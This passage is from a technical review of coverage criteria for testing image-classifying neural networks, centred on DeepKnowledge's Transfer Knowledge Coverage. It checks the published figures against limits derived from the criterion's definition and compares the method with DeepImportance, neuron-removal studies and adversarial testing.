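TKC(T) = |{g(x, K) : x ∈ T}| / ∏ cₙ, with the product over all n ∈ K

where I is the set of most relevant neurons in one layer and K is the set of transfer knowledge neurons. TKC stands for Transfer Knowledge Coverage. In both cases the numerator is the number of different combinations the tests reach and the denominator is the number that exist.

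The two criteria differ only in how they select neurons. DeepImportance selects them from a single layer by their relevance, which depends on the network's output. DeepKnowledge compares how strongly two datasets activate each neuron, and its transfer knowledge neurons can come from any trainable layer. In DeepImportance the tester sets the number of neurons directly, whereas in DeepKnowledge the tester chooses a percentage p, and the method keeps the top p% of the candidates. Missaoui and colleagues do not name the quantity by which they rank the candidates.

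In a small invented case, neuron P has clusters centred on 0.2 and 1.5, neuron Q on 0.5 and 2.0, and neuron R on 0, 1.0 and 3.0. They have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Five test images give these activations:

| Test image | P | Q | R | Combination reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | low, high, middle |
| x₂ | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.7 | high, low, high |
| x₃ | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | low, high, middle |
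| x₄ | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 | high, high, low |
| x₅ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | low, low, low |

Images x₁ and x₃ reach the same combination, so the test set covers 4 of 12 combinations, or 33%. It reaches all seven clusters at least once, so a criterion that counted clusters individually would give it 100%, even though no image combines a high P with a middle R. Counting combinations is meant to address problems like that of the clown with the red nose.

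Adding a fourth neuron with two clusters raises the number of combinations to 24. Five images can reach at most five of them, so the score cannot exceed 5/24, or 20.8%. It reaches that maximum only if the new neuron puts x₁ and x₃ in different clusters. Otherwise it is 4/24, or 16.7%.

### Limits that follow from the definition

The example illustrates two general properties of TKC, which importance-driven coverage shares. The first is a ceiling. Each image reaches one combination, so

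TKC(T) ≤ |T| / ∏ cₙ

whenever there are more combinations than images. With at least two clusters per neuron, n neurons have at least 2ⁿ combinations. A test set of 10,000 images can in principle cover all the combinations of 13 such neurons, of which there are at least 8,192. With 14 neurons the ceiling is 61%, and with 20 it is just under 1%.

Second, adding a neuron to a fixed selection can never raise the score, provided the test set and the existing neurons' clusters stay the same. If the new neuron has c clusters, each combination the tests had already reached splits into c finer ones. The numerator therefore grows by a factor of at most c, while the denominator grows by a factor of exactly c. The score stays the same only if the tests reach every one of these finer combinations.

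Adding images can never lower the score. Missaoui and colleagues call TKC sound for this reason, and Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues offer a proof of the same property for importance-driven coverage on their project website.

A score of 100% may also be impossible however many images are used, because some combinations of clusters cannot occur. If two neurons with two clusters each always rise and fall together, only two of their four combinations can occur, and every larger combination that includes an impossible pair is impossible too. Similarly, ordinary software can contain paths that no input can trigger. Gerasimou and colleagues suggest that combinations absent from the training data may represent edge cases worth testing. Some may be, but the score doesn't distinguish these from combinations that no image can produce.

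Gerasimou and colleagues report that DeepImportance produces 64 to 486 combinations for 6 neurons and 4,096 to 69,984 for 12. These numbers fit its formula, since the lower figures are 2⁶ and 2¹² and the upper ones are products of twos and threes. The MNIST test set's coverage of LeNet-4 falls from 58.8% with 6 neurons to 26.9% with 8, 13.5% with 10 and 4.5% with 12. Using all 84 neurons in the penultimate layer of LeNet-5, with two clusters each, would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations.

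The score also depends on the layer. With four neurons selected, the same test set covers 33.9% of the combinations in LeNet-4's first convolutional layer, 81.6% in its second and 86.0% in its fully connected layer. Gerasimou and colleagues take the increase as confirmation that deeper layers extract more meaningful features. Having fewer clusters per neuron in the deeper layers would also raise coverage, and the comparison doesn't include the number of combinations in each layer.

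They also tested whether their score responds more to meaningful changes than to arbitrary ones. They made two sets of altered images, one with noise in the most relevant 2% of each image's pixels and one with noise in the same number of random pixels, and added each set separately to the original test set. With 6 neurons in LeNet-4, coverage rose from 58.8% to 65.8% with noise in relevant pixels and to 64.2% with noise in random ones. Noise in relevant pixels raised coverage more for all five networks and all four numbers of neurons, whereas k-multisection coverage was higher with noise in random pixels. The effect is small, however. In LeNet-4, noise in random pixels produced most of the same increase, and the difference of 1.6 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.7 points over five runs.

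### The settings sweep

To choose DeepKnowledge's settings, Missaoui and colleagues computed TKC for gained and stable neurons in each range of Hellinger distance, taking the top 10% to 50% of the candidates. The setting they recommend, gained neurons in the lowest range, gave these averages over five runs:

| Network and data | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet4, MNIST | 75.00% | 37.39% | 10.08% | 6.43% | 0.43% |
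| LeNet1, MNIST | 45.27% | 1.64% | 0.35% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| LeNet5, SVHN | 70.12% | 17.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 38.69% | 11.55% | 0.23% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 49.59% | 41.67% | 19.82% | 10.79% | 0.13% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 82.69% | 38.76% | 25.57% | 13.12% | 0.62% |

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the top 10% is 14 neurons and the top 50% is 73.

On MNIST and SVHN, coverage of stable neurons was 100% when the top 10% of candidates were selected and stayed there up to 50%. Missaoui and colleagues want a criterion that is hard but not impossible to cover, so they reject stable neurons, which they think fail to capture diverse features. They prefer gained neurons with the lowest distances because coverage of these declines gradually as more are selected.

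This decline is weak evidence in favour of the chosen neurons. Adding neurons to a fixed selection can't raise TKC, and usually lowers it steeply because the number of combinations multiplies. Randomly chosen neurons would normally give a falling curve too, but the sweep doesn't include one for comparison. A flat line at 100% is more unusual. One possible cause is the rule in DeepImportance's code that gives a nearly inactive neuron a single cluster. If DeepKnowledge kept that rule, a selection of such neurons would have only one combination, which any image would cover. The stable neurons might then reach 100% coverage because they hardly respond to anything.

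### Scores above their own ceiling

The scores in the first column of the sweep are higher than the definition allows. Each neuron has at least two clusters, so the number of neurons sets a minimum number of combinations. Each test image covers at most one combination, so the score cannot exceed the number of test images divided by that minimum. The middle two columns below are calculated from the definition, using 10,000 test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about 26,000 for SVHN.

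| Network and data | Neurons (top 10%) | Fewest combinations | Highest possible TKC | Reported TKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet4, MNIST | 15 | 32,768 | 30.5% | 75.00% |
| LeNet1, MNIST | 17 | 131,072 | 7.6% | 45.27% |
| LeNet5, SVHN | 35 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | below 0.0001% | 70.12% |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 35 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | below 0.0001% | 38.69% |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 32,768 | 30.5% | 49.59% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 14 | 16,384 | 61.0% | 82.69% |

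All six reported scores are above the limit, and for SVHN they are above it by a factor of several hundred thousand.

Missaoui and colleagues also give two pairs of numbers for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 that help to locate the problem: [86, 104] for 14 neurons and [11994, 1934664] for 73. They present these as examples of how the number of combinations grows, but each pair must be the number of combinations covered and the total, because 86/104 is 82.69% and 11,994/1,934,664 is 0.62%, exactly the scores in the sweep. Both totals are far too small, since 14 neurons have at least 16,384 combinations and 73 have at least about 9 × 10²¹. Covering 11,994 combinations is also impossible with 10,000 test images if each image covers only one.

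These numbers would make sense if the software counted the combinations in each layer separately and added the counts. Fourteen neurons with two clusters each, spread over three layers as 6, 5 and 3, have 64 + 32 + 8 = 104 combinations. Each image would then reach one combination in every layer that has selected neurons, so 10,000 images could cover 11,994 combinations. DeepImportance works on one layer at a time, and adding its results for several layers would be an easy way to extend it to neurons from the whole network.

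This is a conjecture. The released DeepImportance code multiplies the cluster counts, as the formula requires, so it is not the source of the discrepancy. Confirming or refuting the conjecture would require checking the line in DeepKnowledge's own code that computes the total number of combinations.

Counting combinations within each layer and adding the counts would keep the totals manageable, but the score would no longer reflect combinations of a neuron in an early layer with one in a late layer. It would also lose the second property derived above. The five invented images reach 4 of 12 combinations. Suppose the fourth neuron is in another layer and the images reach both of its clusters. The total becomes 12 + 2 = 14 and the images cover 4 + 2 = 6, so adding the neuron raises the score from 33% to 43%.

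### Changing the out-of-distribution dataset

DeepKnowledge uses the OOD dataset only to select neurons, yet the choice has a large effect on the score. Missaoui and colleagues repeated the procedure with different OOD sets of 800 images each and otherwise, they report, the same settings:

| Network and ID data | OOD data | TK neurons | TKC, top 30% | TKC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST | Fashion MNIST | 29 | 30.23% | 38.32% |
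| LeNet1, MNIST | EMNIST | 12 | 71.43% | 49.44% |
| LeNet4, MNIST | Fashion MNIST | 24 | 28.89% | 34.30% |
| LeNet4, MNIST | EMNIST | 12 | 66.67% | 50.13% |
| LeNet5, SVHN | EMNIST | 87 | 39.71% | 8.71% |
| LeNet5, SVHN | GTSRB | 75 | 14.01% | 1.37% |

When the top 30% of neurons are selected using images of handwritten letters and digits instead of clothing, LeNet1's coverage more than doubles, although the network and the test images are the same. A tester could therefore raise a test set's score by changing the images used for selection, without adding a test.

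Part of the increase probably comes from having fewer neurons to cover. Thirty per cent of 29 is about nine neurons, while 30% of 12 is about four, and four neurons have far fewer combinations. This can't explain everything, because with LeNet5 both the number of neurons and the coverage fall when traffic signs replace EMNIST. Missaoui and colleagues add that most of the selected neurons change with the OOD dataset. This casts doubt on the idea that DeepKnowledge finds a network's general-purpose neurons, since one would expect many of those to be selected whichever OOD dataset is used. Missaoui and colleagues conclude that the ID and OOD images should belong to the same "macro" category.

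Two of the scores rise when more neurons are selected, which the definition makes impossible if the top 30% is a subset of all the neurons. For LeNet1 with Fashion MNIST, the score rises from 30.23% with the top 30% to 38.32% with all 29 neurons, and for LeNet4 it rises from 28.89% to 34.30%. The 38.32% is also far above the possible maximum, because with 29 neurons, 10,000 images can cover at most about 0.002% of the combinations.

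Counting the combinations in each layer and adding them up would permit both results, and it would also account for the 71.43%, which is 5/7. For three or four neurons with two to five clusters each, the number of combinations across all the neurons is a product of twos, threes, fours and fives, and is at most 625. No such product is divisible by 7, so the score cannot be exactly 5/7, and the products are too small for any other fraction to round to 71.43%. A sum can be 7, for example when one layer has two neurons with two clusters each, giving four combinations, and another has one neuron with three clusters, giving three. Averaging several runs could also produce 71.43%, but it could not raise a score above its maximum.

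The sweep and this experiment also give different results. For LeNet1 on MNIST with the top 30% of neurons, TKC is 0.35% in the sweep and 30.23% in the OOD experiment, both with Fashion MNIST as the OOD data. The number of neurons is enough to explain the difference. The top 10% was 17 neurons in the sweep, so the top 30% was about 51, compared with about nine in the OOD experiment. It is less clear why the number of candidates fell from about 170 to 29. The number of OOD images affects which neurons count as gained, but Missaoui and colleagues give that number (800) only for the later experiment. Because the same percentage of candidates can mean different numbers of neurons, anyone who reports TKC needs to state the number of neurons and the total number of combinations with it.

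### More images and the comparison with DeepImportance

Missaoui and colleagues also computed TKC for a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of each test set. For LeNet4 on MNIST, with the top 20% of neurons, the score rose from 25.75% to 31.23%, 35.33% and 37.39%. They take the increase as a sign that TKC detects semantic diversity. Adding images can never lower the score, so a stronger test would compare a varied test set with a repetitive one of the same size. The score also rises more slowly as images are added, and a quarter of the images already covers more than two thirds of the combinations that the whole set covers.

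In the same comparison, importance-driven coverage for LeNet4 with four neurons stayed at 12.50% for all four sizes, which makes TKC look much more responsive. With two clusters per neuron, 12.50% means that 10,000 handwritten digits reach only 2 of 16 cluster combinations. Gerasimou and colleagues had reported between 33.9% and 86.0% for LeNet-4 with four neurons, depending on the layer. The gap is wider with six neurons, at 3.12% against 58.8%. Some difference is normal because the two groups trained their networks separately, but one this large suggests that Missaoui and colleagues ran DeepImportance on neurons that hardly varied. A comparison of the two criteria should first reproduce the older one's published results.

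### Covering features and decision paths instead

*Weight-Based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2022) condenses the activations of each layer into a few features and divides each feature's range into intervals. It then builds a Bayesian network in which each feature is a node with a table of probabilities. The table gives the probability that the feature falls in each interval, given the intervals of features in the layer before. To estimate a feature's importance, the method disturbs the feature and measures how much the Bayesian network's probabilities change. More important features get more weight in the coverage score.

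For example, suppose one feature has a weight of 0.75 and another a weight of 0.25, and the tests reach half of the first feature's intervals and all of the second's. A weighted average gives 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 62.5%, while an unweighted one gives 75%. Because such a score adds up features, the highest score the tests can reach does not collapse as the number of features grows. The probability tables also address the problem of impossible combinations, because they record which intervals tend to occur together. However, the tester must trust the condensed features, each of which mixes many neurons and may have no clear meaning.

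Neuron Path Coverage, the criterion proposed in *NPC*, uses relevance propagation like DeepImportance, but it picks the most relevant neurons in every layer for each image, which together form the image's critical decision path. It groups the training images of each class by the similarity of their paths and merges each group into one representative path. For a test image, it measures how closely either the image's own path or its activations along the representative path match those from the training data. It divides the range of this measure into sections and counts how many the test set reaches.

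In Neuron Path Coverage, the number of sections grows with the number of representative paths, not exponentially with the number of neurons on them, so a path can be long without making the criterion impossible to satisfy. An image of a "7" that the network recognises by an unusual path also counts as new, even if every neuron involved has been active before. TKC registers such an image only if the unusual path includes one of the selected neurons and moves that neuron's activation into a different cluster. However, Neuron Path Coverage takes its paths from the training data alone, as DeepImportance does with its neurons, so it has no counterpart to DeepKnowledge's comparison with a second dataset.

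## Whether the selected neurons carry the network's generalisation

DeepKnowledge's comparison with a second dataset is useful only if the neurons it picks contribute to the network's performance on new data. Otherwise, a test set that exercises them thoroughly is no better than one that exercises any other small group of neurons. Missaoui and colleagues address this with a retraining experiment and conclude that transfer knowledge (TK) neurons are "key contributors to the model generalization capability". They also write that their analysis establishes a causal relationship between neurons and the network's overall predictive performance.

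### Retraining on images that activate the selected neurons

They split each test set into T1, with 60% of the images, and T2, with 40%. From T2 they picked the images that activate the TK neurons most strongly. They made a second set in a similar way using randomly chosen neurons, excluding images already in the first, and a third set by attacking images with PGD. They then retrained each network separately on each set for ten passes through the data and measured its accuracy on T1.

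| Network and data | Before | TK-selected images | Random neurons | PGD images | Gain from TK-selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST | 97.75% | 98.84% | 91.69% | 9.74% | 1.09 points |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.10% | 99.04% | 98.89% | 9.32% | 0.94 points |
| LeNet5, SVHN | 84.51% | 85.12% | 84.18% | 19.58% | 0.61 points |
| ResNet18 (probably), CIFAR-10 | 93.05% | 99.88% | 89.94% | 10.97% | 6.83 points |
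| ResNet18, SVHN | 95.77% | 95.90% | 95.56% | 6.69% | 0.13 points |

The five gains range from 0.13 to 6.83 percentage points. Missaoui and colleagues report an average of 1%, but the mean is 1.92 points, or 0.69 without the CIFAR-10 result. They concede that the improvement is limited and in some cases close to that of the random set, and base their conclusion on its consistency across networks and datasets.

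That consistency depends on some very small differences. For ResNet18 on SVHN, T1 has about 15,600 images, so a gain of 0.13 percentage points means about 20 more correct answers. For LeNet5 on MNIST, the TK-selected set beats the random set by nine images out of 6,000. The published table has one figure per cell and doesn't show how much the results vary between retraining runs. Repeating the retraining could easily change this many answers.

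### Set sizes and the CIFAR-10 result

The reported sizes of the retraining sets don't fit the split. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images, so T2 should have 4,000 for each. But Missaoui and colleagues report selecting 6,000 images for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. Only the SVHN figure, 3,000 out of about 10,400, is possible.

The proportions may have been reversed, with T2 the larger part. The 6,000 MNIST images would then be all of T2, so the method would have taken every image instead of selecting some, and none would be left for a random set that must not overlap with the selected one. If some of the images came from T1 instead, the networks were trained on part of the data later used to score them.

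The rule for selecting inputs is also unclear. Missaoui and colleagues write that they kept only inputs that produce the highest activation for all TK neurons. Apart from ties, a neuron reaches its highest activation on one image, so this rule, taken literally, would keep at most one image. They must have used some threshold for "high" but don't report it. They also describe the chosen images as those that improve coverage, which is a different property. A set of images that all activate the same neurons strongly would reach few cluster combinations and add little to TKC.

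The accuracy of 99.88% on CIFAR-10 is hard to believe. Calculating from the published percentages, the network made 417 mistakes on the 6,000 images in T1 before retraining and 7 afterwards, so retraining on 5,000 extra images removed 98% of its errors. Retraining removed only 3% to 4% of the errors on SVHN and about half on MNIST. Overlap between the retraining images and T1 could explain part of the CIFAR-10 result, but probably not all of it. Even if all 5,000 images came from T1 and the network learned every one perfectly, the other 1,000 would produce about 70 mistakes at the old error rate, ten times the number reported. Another possible explanation is a mix-up between training accuracy and test accuracy. Without the CIFAR-10 row, the largest gain is 1.09 points.

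### Comparison sets that damage the network

Retraining on the random set lowered LeNet1's accuracy on MNIST from 97.75% to 91.69%, so the network made nearly four times as many mistakes. This is odd, because the added images are ordinary handwritten digits from the same source as the training data and should do little harm. Missaoui and colleagues mention that retraining on small datasets makes performance decline after the tenth pass. This suggests that they continued training on the small sets alone, although they describe the sets as additions to the training data. A network that trains further on a small set can lose some of what it learned before. If that happened here, the experiment measured which small set does the least damage, and the answer might depend on the number and variety of images in each.

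The rule against overlap also puts the random set at a disadvantage. DeepKnowledge selects its images first, and the set for the random neurons is drawn from the rest. If images that cause strong activation tend to be clear and typical, the random set will contain more unclear ones. A fairer comparison would draw sets of equal size independently and repeat the draw many times.

The PGD results are even stranger. Training on attacked images with their correct labels, called adversarial training, is meant to make a network resist attacks. It usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat, but the network still recognises most of them. Here accuracy fell to about 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which a network with ten possible answers would get by guessing or by always giving the same answer. The 19.58% and 6.69% on SVHN could also come from always giving the same answer, because some digits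 appear in house numbers much more often than others.

A drop this complete more likely comes from a fault in the procedure, such as wrong labels on the attacked images or pixel values on a different scale from the originals. Missaoui and colleagues, who call the drop unsurprising, did not measure accuracy on attacked images, where adversarial training should help. The large gap between the TK-selected and PGD columns is therefore not evidence that the TK-selected images are better training data.

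### From useful images to important neurons

Even if all these problems were solved and the TK-selected images reliably raised accuracy, the conclusion about neurons would not follow. Missaoui and colleagues reason that the images improve accuracy and so contain meaningful features, and that the TK neurons are therefore sensitive to such features and must contribute to generalisation. But a neuron can respond to a useful feature even if the rest of the network does not use its response.

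In an extreme case, a neuron could respond strongly to well-formed digits while every weight leading out of it is zero. DeepKnowledge could select this neuron because it selects neurons using only their activations. The images that activate the neuron might be excellent training data, yet deleting it would not change any of the network's answers. Retraining can't reveal that the neuron has no effect, because it alters weights throughout the network and leaves the selected neurons in place.

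The experiment also measures the wrong kind of accuracy for the claim. It tests the retrained networks on T1, which consists of ID images, but shifted images would have been more relevant.

### Removing neurons in TX-Ray

A more direct way to test whether a neuron matters is to remove it, usually by fixing its output at a constant value, and see how the network's answers change. In TX-Ray, Rethmeier and colleagues did this with the Wikipedia model they had trained further to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, removing four groups of its 1,500 neurons.

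The model's score is its F1, which combines the share of its "positive" predictions that are correct with the share of positive reviews that it labels as positive. The unpruned model had an F1 of about 80% on the test reviews. The changes in the table are relative to that score, so a drop from 80% to 77% counts as −3.75%. "Activation" means the sum of a neuron's recorded activations on the words for which it was the most active neuron.

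| Neurons removed | Share of total activation | Change in training F1 | Change in test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 740 with no preferred words after the further training | none | +3.65% | +2.80% |
| 20 least active of those with preferred words | 0.004% | −3.79% | 0.00% |
| 20 most active | 83.12% | −4.99% | −1.43% |
| 85 that gained their first preferred words in the further training | 3.006% | −3.71% | −3.87% |

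The first row gives some support to the idea behind both methods. Nearly half the neurons were never the most active on any word, and the model did slightly better without them. A record of the most active neurons can therefore help find neurons that a network doesn't need, at least within a single layer.

The other rows show that activation is an uncertain guide to importance. The 20 most active neurons account for 83% of the activation, but removing them reduced test performance less than removing the 85 gained neurons, which account for 3%. Rethmeier and colleagues suggest that other neurons partly duplicate what the model learned in its original training, but do not duplicate the 85 gained neurons. Part of the difference may be due to removing more neurons in the second case. They did not remove random groups of 20, 85 or 740 neurons for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much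 of each change depends on which neurons they chose.

None of the four groups corresponds to DeepKnowledge's TK neurons. Rethmeier and colleagues chose the groups by whether the neurons' word lists were empty and by their total activation, not by Hellinger distance. The 85 "gained" neurons fit TX-Ray's definition of the term, which differs from DeepKnowledge's. The closest counterpart to TK neurons would be those with similar word lists for Wikipedia and the film reviews before any further training, but TX-Ray's pruning test didn't isolate these. The test also measured the effect of removing neurons only on film reviews, so it can't show whether any group helps the model generalise to another kind of text.

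### Networks that generalise well depend less on single neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked how far a network's performance depends on individual neurons. They removed neurons in random order by fixing their activations at zero. In convolutional networks they removed whole feature maps, each the output of one set of weights at all positions in the image. They plotted accuracy against the share removed. The area under this curve is large when a network tolerates the loss of many neurons.

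The researchers expected networks that memorise their training data to be more fragile. Such a network has to store the answer to each image separately, which uses more of its capacity, so removing neurons at random is more likely to destroy a stored answer. To force networks to memorise, they shuffled some of the training labels. These networks did lose accuracy faster as neurons were removed, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the photograph collection ImageNet, although networks with more shuffled labels did not always lose accuracy faster than those with fewer.

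The pattern also held without false labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on unmodified CIFAR-10, varying only the initial weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that generalised best withstood removal better than the five that generalised worst. They also trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 different settings and found a Spearman correlation of 0.914 between the area under the curve and test accuracy. This correlation compares two rankings and reaches 1 when they agree completely.

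A strong correlation in one set of experiments may not hold in others. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization? (2026)* compares eight single measures of a network with its generalisation gap, which is how much worse it does on test data than on training data. None of the eight consistently ranks networks well across settings. In one ResNet18 setting, the best of them puts 16.2% of pairs in the wrong order.

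Morcos and colleagues also tested whether one can recognise an important neuron by what it responds to. They computed a selectivity index for each neuron,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on images of a 7 and 1 on other digits has an index of 0.5, and one that responds only to 7s has an index of 1. They then removed neurons individually and measured how much the loss on test data rose. On MNIST, the correlation between selectivity and this effect was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Selective feature maps in the ImageNet network mattered no more than unselective ones.

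Morcos and colleagues found much the same when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which is also high for a neuron that carries information about several classes. They also found that batch normalisation, a common training technique that keeps activations within a steady range, made networks more robust to removal. It lowered the selectivity of their feature maps and raised their mutual information, so information about a class was less concentrated in particular feature maps.

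These results count against DeepKnowledge's way of inferring importance. Morcos and colleagues warn that interpreting a network through activation maximisation, on which DeepKnowledge builds, may be misleading. However, they did not study transfer between datasets, and a neuron's preferences can be stable without being selective for a class. They took training and test data from the same distribution, and leave open whether the results hold when the distributions differ.

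A network that stays accurate when neurons are removed at random may still depend on a small group of them. Suppose that 14 of a network's 1,000 neurons were each indispensable. Removing 100 at random would hit at least one of the 14 about 77% of the time, so accuracy would usually collapse early. A network that stays accurate after such removals therefore probably has few indispensable neurons. But if the 14 neurons can substitute for one another, the network may fail only when it loses all of them, which rarely happens with random removal. Testing whether the network depends on that group requires removing the whole group deliberately.

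### Activations and accuracy on shifted data

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, did compare a coverage score with accuracy on OOD data. Their score uses every neuron in the layers they examine. For each neuron they multiply the activation z by a gradient that reflects how much the neuron influences the answer and how confident the network is. They then convert the product to a value between 0 and 1, called the neuron's state:

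state = σ(α · z · ∂D/∂z)

Here D is the distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the network's output probabilities and an even spread over all classes, α controls how finely the formula distinguishes small differences, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Next they record how densely the training data fill each part of that range. A part counts as fully covered if the density reaches a set level r, and as partly covered below that:

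coverage(state) = min(density(state), r) / r

In an invented example, we divide a neuron's range into four equal intervals with densities of 2.4, 1.2, 0.4 and 0, and set r at 1. The intervals have coverages of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0, so the neuron's score is their average, 0.6. The network's score is the average of its neurons' scores. Liu and colleagues expect a network with a higher score to do better on new data, because the training data have exercised more of its possible states.

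They tested this on four image collections, each with four domains, such as photographs and sketches. For each domain, they trained on the other three and tested on that one. They computed the coverage score and the accuracy on the unseen domain every 300 training steps, then measured the Spearman correlation between the two. For comparison, they did the same with validation accuracy, the accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, in place of the coverage score. The table gives averages over the four collections and three runs. ViT-t16 and ViT-b16 are vision transformers, a different design from the convolutional ResNets.

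| Network | Correlation, validation accuracy | Correlation, coverage | OOD accuracy of version chosen by validation | OOD accuracy of version chosen by coverage | Best available version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 61.77% | 62.47% | 64.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 68.34% | 68.51% | 70.65% |
| ViT-t16 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 61.19% | 61.73% | 63.46% |
| ViT-b16 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 73.03% | 74.10% | 76.16% |

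Coverage had a higher correlation than validation accuracy in 15 of the 16 combinations of network and image collection, so activations do contain some information that validation accuracy misses about performance under a shift. The practical benefit is small, at 0.17 to 1.07 points of OOD accuracy. The correlations for coverage also vary from 0.20 to 0.99, and the highest is less impressive than it looks because validation accuracy also reached 0.99 in that case. Many quantities rise together as a network learns, and this partly accounts for a correlation between successive versions of one network.

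Liu and colleagues studied a related task, using coverage to recognise OOD images. In one comparison on ImageNet, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, a score based on raw activations wrongly accepted 35.72% of the OOD images. Multiplying the activations by their gradients reduced this to 16.58%. These results suggest that raw activation, which is all DeepKnowledge uses to select neurons, is a poor basis for selection. They don't show which neurons cause good performance on OOD data, because Liu and colleagues did not remove neurons or look for a special group of them.

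### An experiment that would settle the question

Missaoui and colleagues propose pruning as future work to make networks more robust and accurate. A pruning experiment could also test their causal claim. One would select a trained network's TK neurons with one OOD dataset, remove them without retraining, and measure accuracy on ID images and on several kinds of shifted images not used in the selection. The shifted images need correct labels, so a digit classifier could be tested on blurred digits, noisy digits or digits from another collection, but not on pictures of clothing. Using many kinds of shift matters because results from a few can be unreliable. On a wildlife dataset with 323 domains, Liu and colleagues found that their correlation rose as they included more of the OOD data.

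For comparison, the same experiment has to remove many other groups with the same number of neurons. These neurons should come from the same layers as the TK neurons, because Morcos and colleagues found that removals in early layers do more damage. They should also have similar average activations and each be the most active neuron on a similar number of images. Otherwise the TK neurons might seem important only because they are very active. It would also be useful to compare the TK neurons with those that DeepImportance selects, which are known to contribute to the network's output.

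A larger loss on shifted images than on ID images after removing the TK neurons, relative to removing matched groups, would support the claim. Suppose a network scores 98% on ID images and 80% on shifted ones, and removing a typical matched group lowers these scores to 96% and 78%. If removing the TK neurons gives 96% and 70%, it does no more damage than removing the matched group on ID images but lowers accuracy on shifted images by 8 more points, as one would expect of neurons that transfer knowledge. If it gives 90% and 72%, the additional loss is 6 points on both, so the TK neurons are more important than the matched neurons, but no more so for new kinds of data than for familiar ones.

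Some details of the experiment could change its result. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing feature maps at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero, so the experiment should try both. If DeepKnowledge treats each position in a convolutional layer as a separate neuron, removing one position may have little effect because the same weights still operate at neighbouring positions, so the experiment should also remove whole feature maps. Because the remaining neurons can compensate for those removed, it would be sensible to remove increasing shares of the TK neurons and compare the results at each step with those for the matched groups. Most TK neurons change with the OOD dataset, so the test would have to be repeated with several selection datasets and several separately trained networks. If the TK neurons still contributed no more to accuracy under a shift than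 the matched ones, there would be no reason to give them a larger share of the testing effort.

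## How the approach compares with adversarial testing

Missaoui and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence for DeepKnowledge. They add adversarial examples to a test set, find that Transfer Knowledge Coverage (TKC) rises, and conclude that the criterion helps engineers detect attacks. Their abstract reports an improvement of "up to 10 percentage points over state-of-the-art coverage criteria". Judging this claim requires distinguishing adversarial testing, which searches for inputs that a network gets wrong, from a coverage criterion, which scores a set of tests without checking whether the network's answers are correct.

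### A search for failures and a score for a test set

Suppose a network correctly reads 970 of 1,000 labelled pictures of digits. A tester runs PGD on those 970, with a limit on how much each image may change, and finds altered copies of 400 that the network misreads. The correct answer for each copy is known. The attack also puts an upper bound on the network's robustness, since at most 570 of the 1,000 digits withstand every alteration within the limit, and a stronger attack might lower that number. TKC for the same 1,000 pictures might be 25%. That figure doesn't identify any failing images and doesn't depend on how many of the pictures the network misread.

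The attacks that Missaoui and colleagues use need a correct label for each starting image and access to the network's weights. They can also be slow. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single robustness test takes thousands of runs of the network. TKC needs no labels and runs the network once on each test image, but it requires the training data and a second dataset, and the score depends heavily on the choice of second dataset.

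An attack stays close to the images it starts from. If none of the 1,000 digits is a 7 with a crossbar, the attack will not produce one, however badly the network classifies them. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, name this as a drawback of all methods that perturb pixels. A crossed 7 can raise TKC if it moves a selected neuron into a new cluster, but the tester still has to check whether the network's output is correct.

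Some tools combine coverage measurement with a search for errors. The generator in *DeepXplore* changes images step by step to raise neuron coverage and make several networks disagree. A later tool, DLFuzz, does something similar with one network. According to Guo and colleagues, such tools rest on the assumption that higher coverage makes errors more likely to surface. Missaoui and colleagues make the adversarial images first and measure coverage afterwards, rather than using TKC to steer a search.

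### What the attacks did to the scores

For each test set, Missaoui and colleagues made altered images with FGSM, BIM, MIM and PGD. They added enough of these images to equal 30% of the original set, apparently one attack at a time, and recomputed each score. The table gives the score before the addition and the highest score from any of the four attacks. TKC is measured on the top 20% of transfer knowledge (TK) neurons.

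| Network and data | TKC | k-multisection coverage | Boundary coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST | 1.64% → 3.72% | 69.20% → 83.60% | 7.97% → 46.01% | 20.05% → 20.05% |
| LeNet4, MNIST | 37.39% → 51.11% | 62.71% → 84.70% | 15.47% → 47.61% | 23.80% → 23.80% |
| LeNet5, SVHN | 17.88% → 19.21% | 54.33% → 71.60% | 22.67% → 46.50% | 73.21% → 77.85% |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 41.67% → 50.07% | 44.73% → 66.11% | 9.10% → 46.20% | 74.28% → 75.03% |
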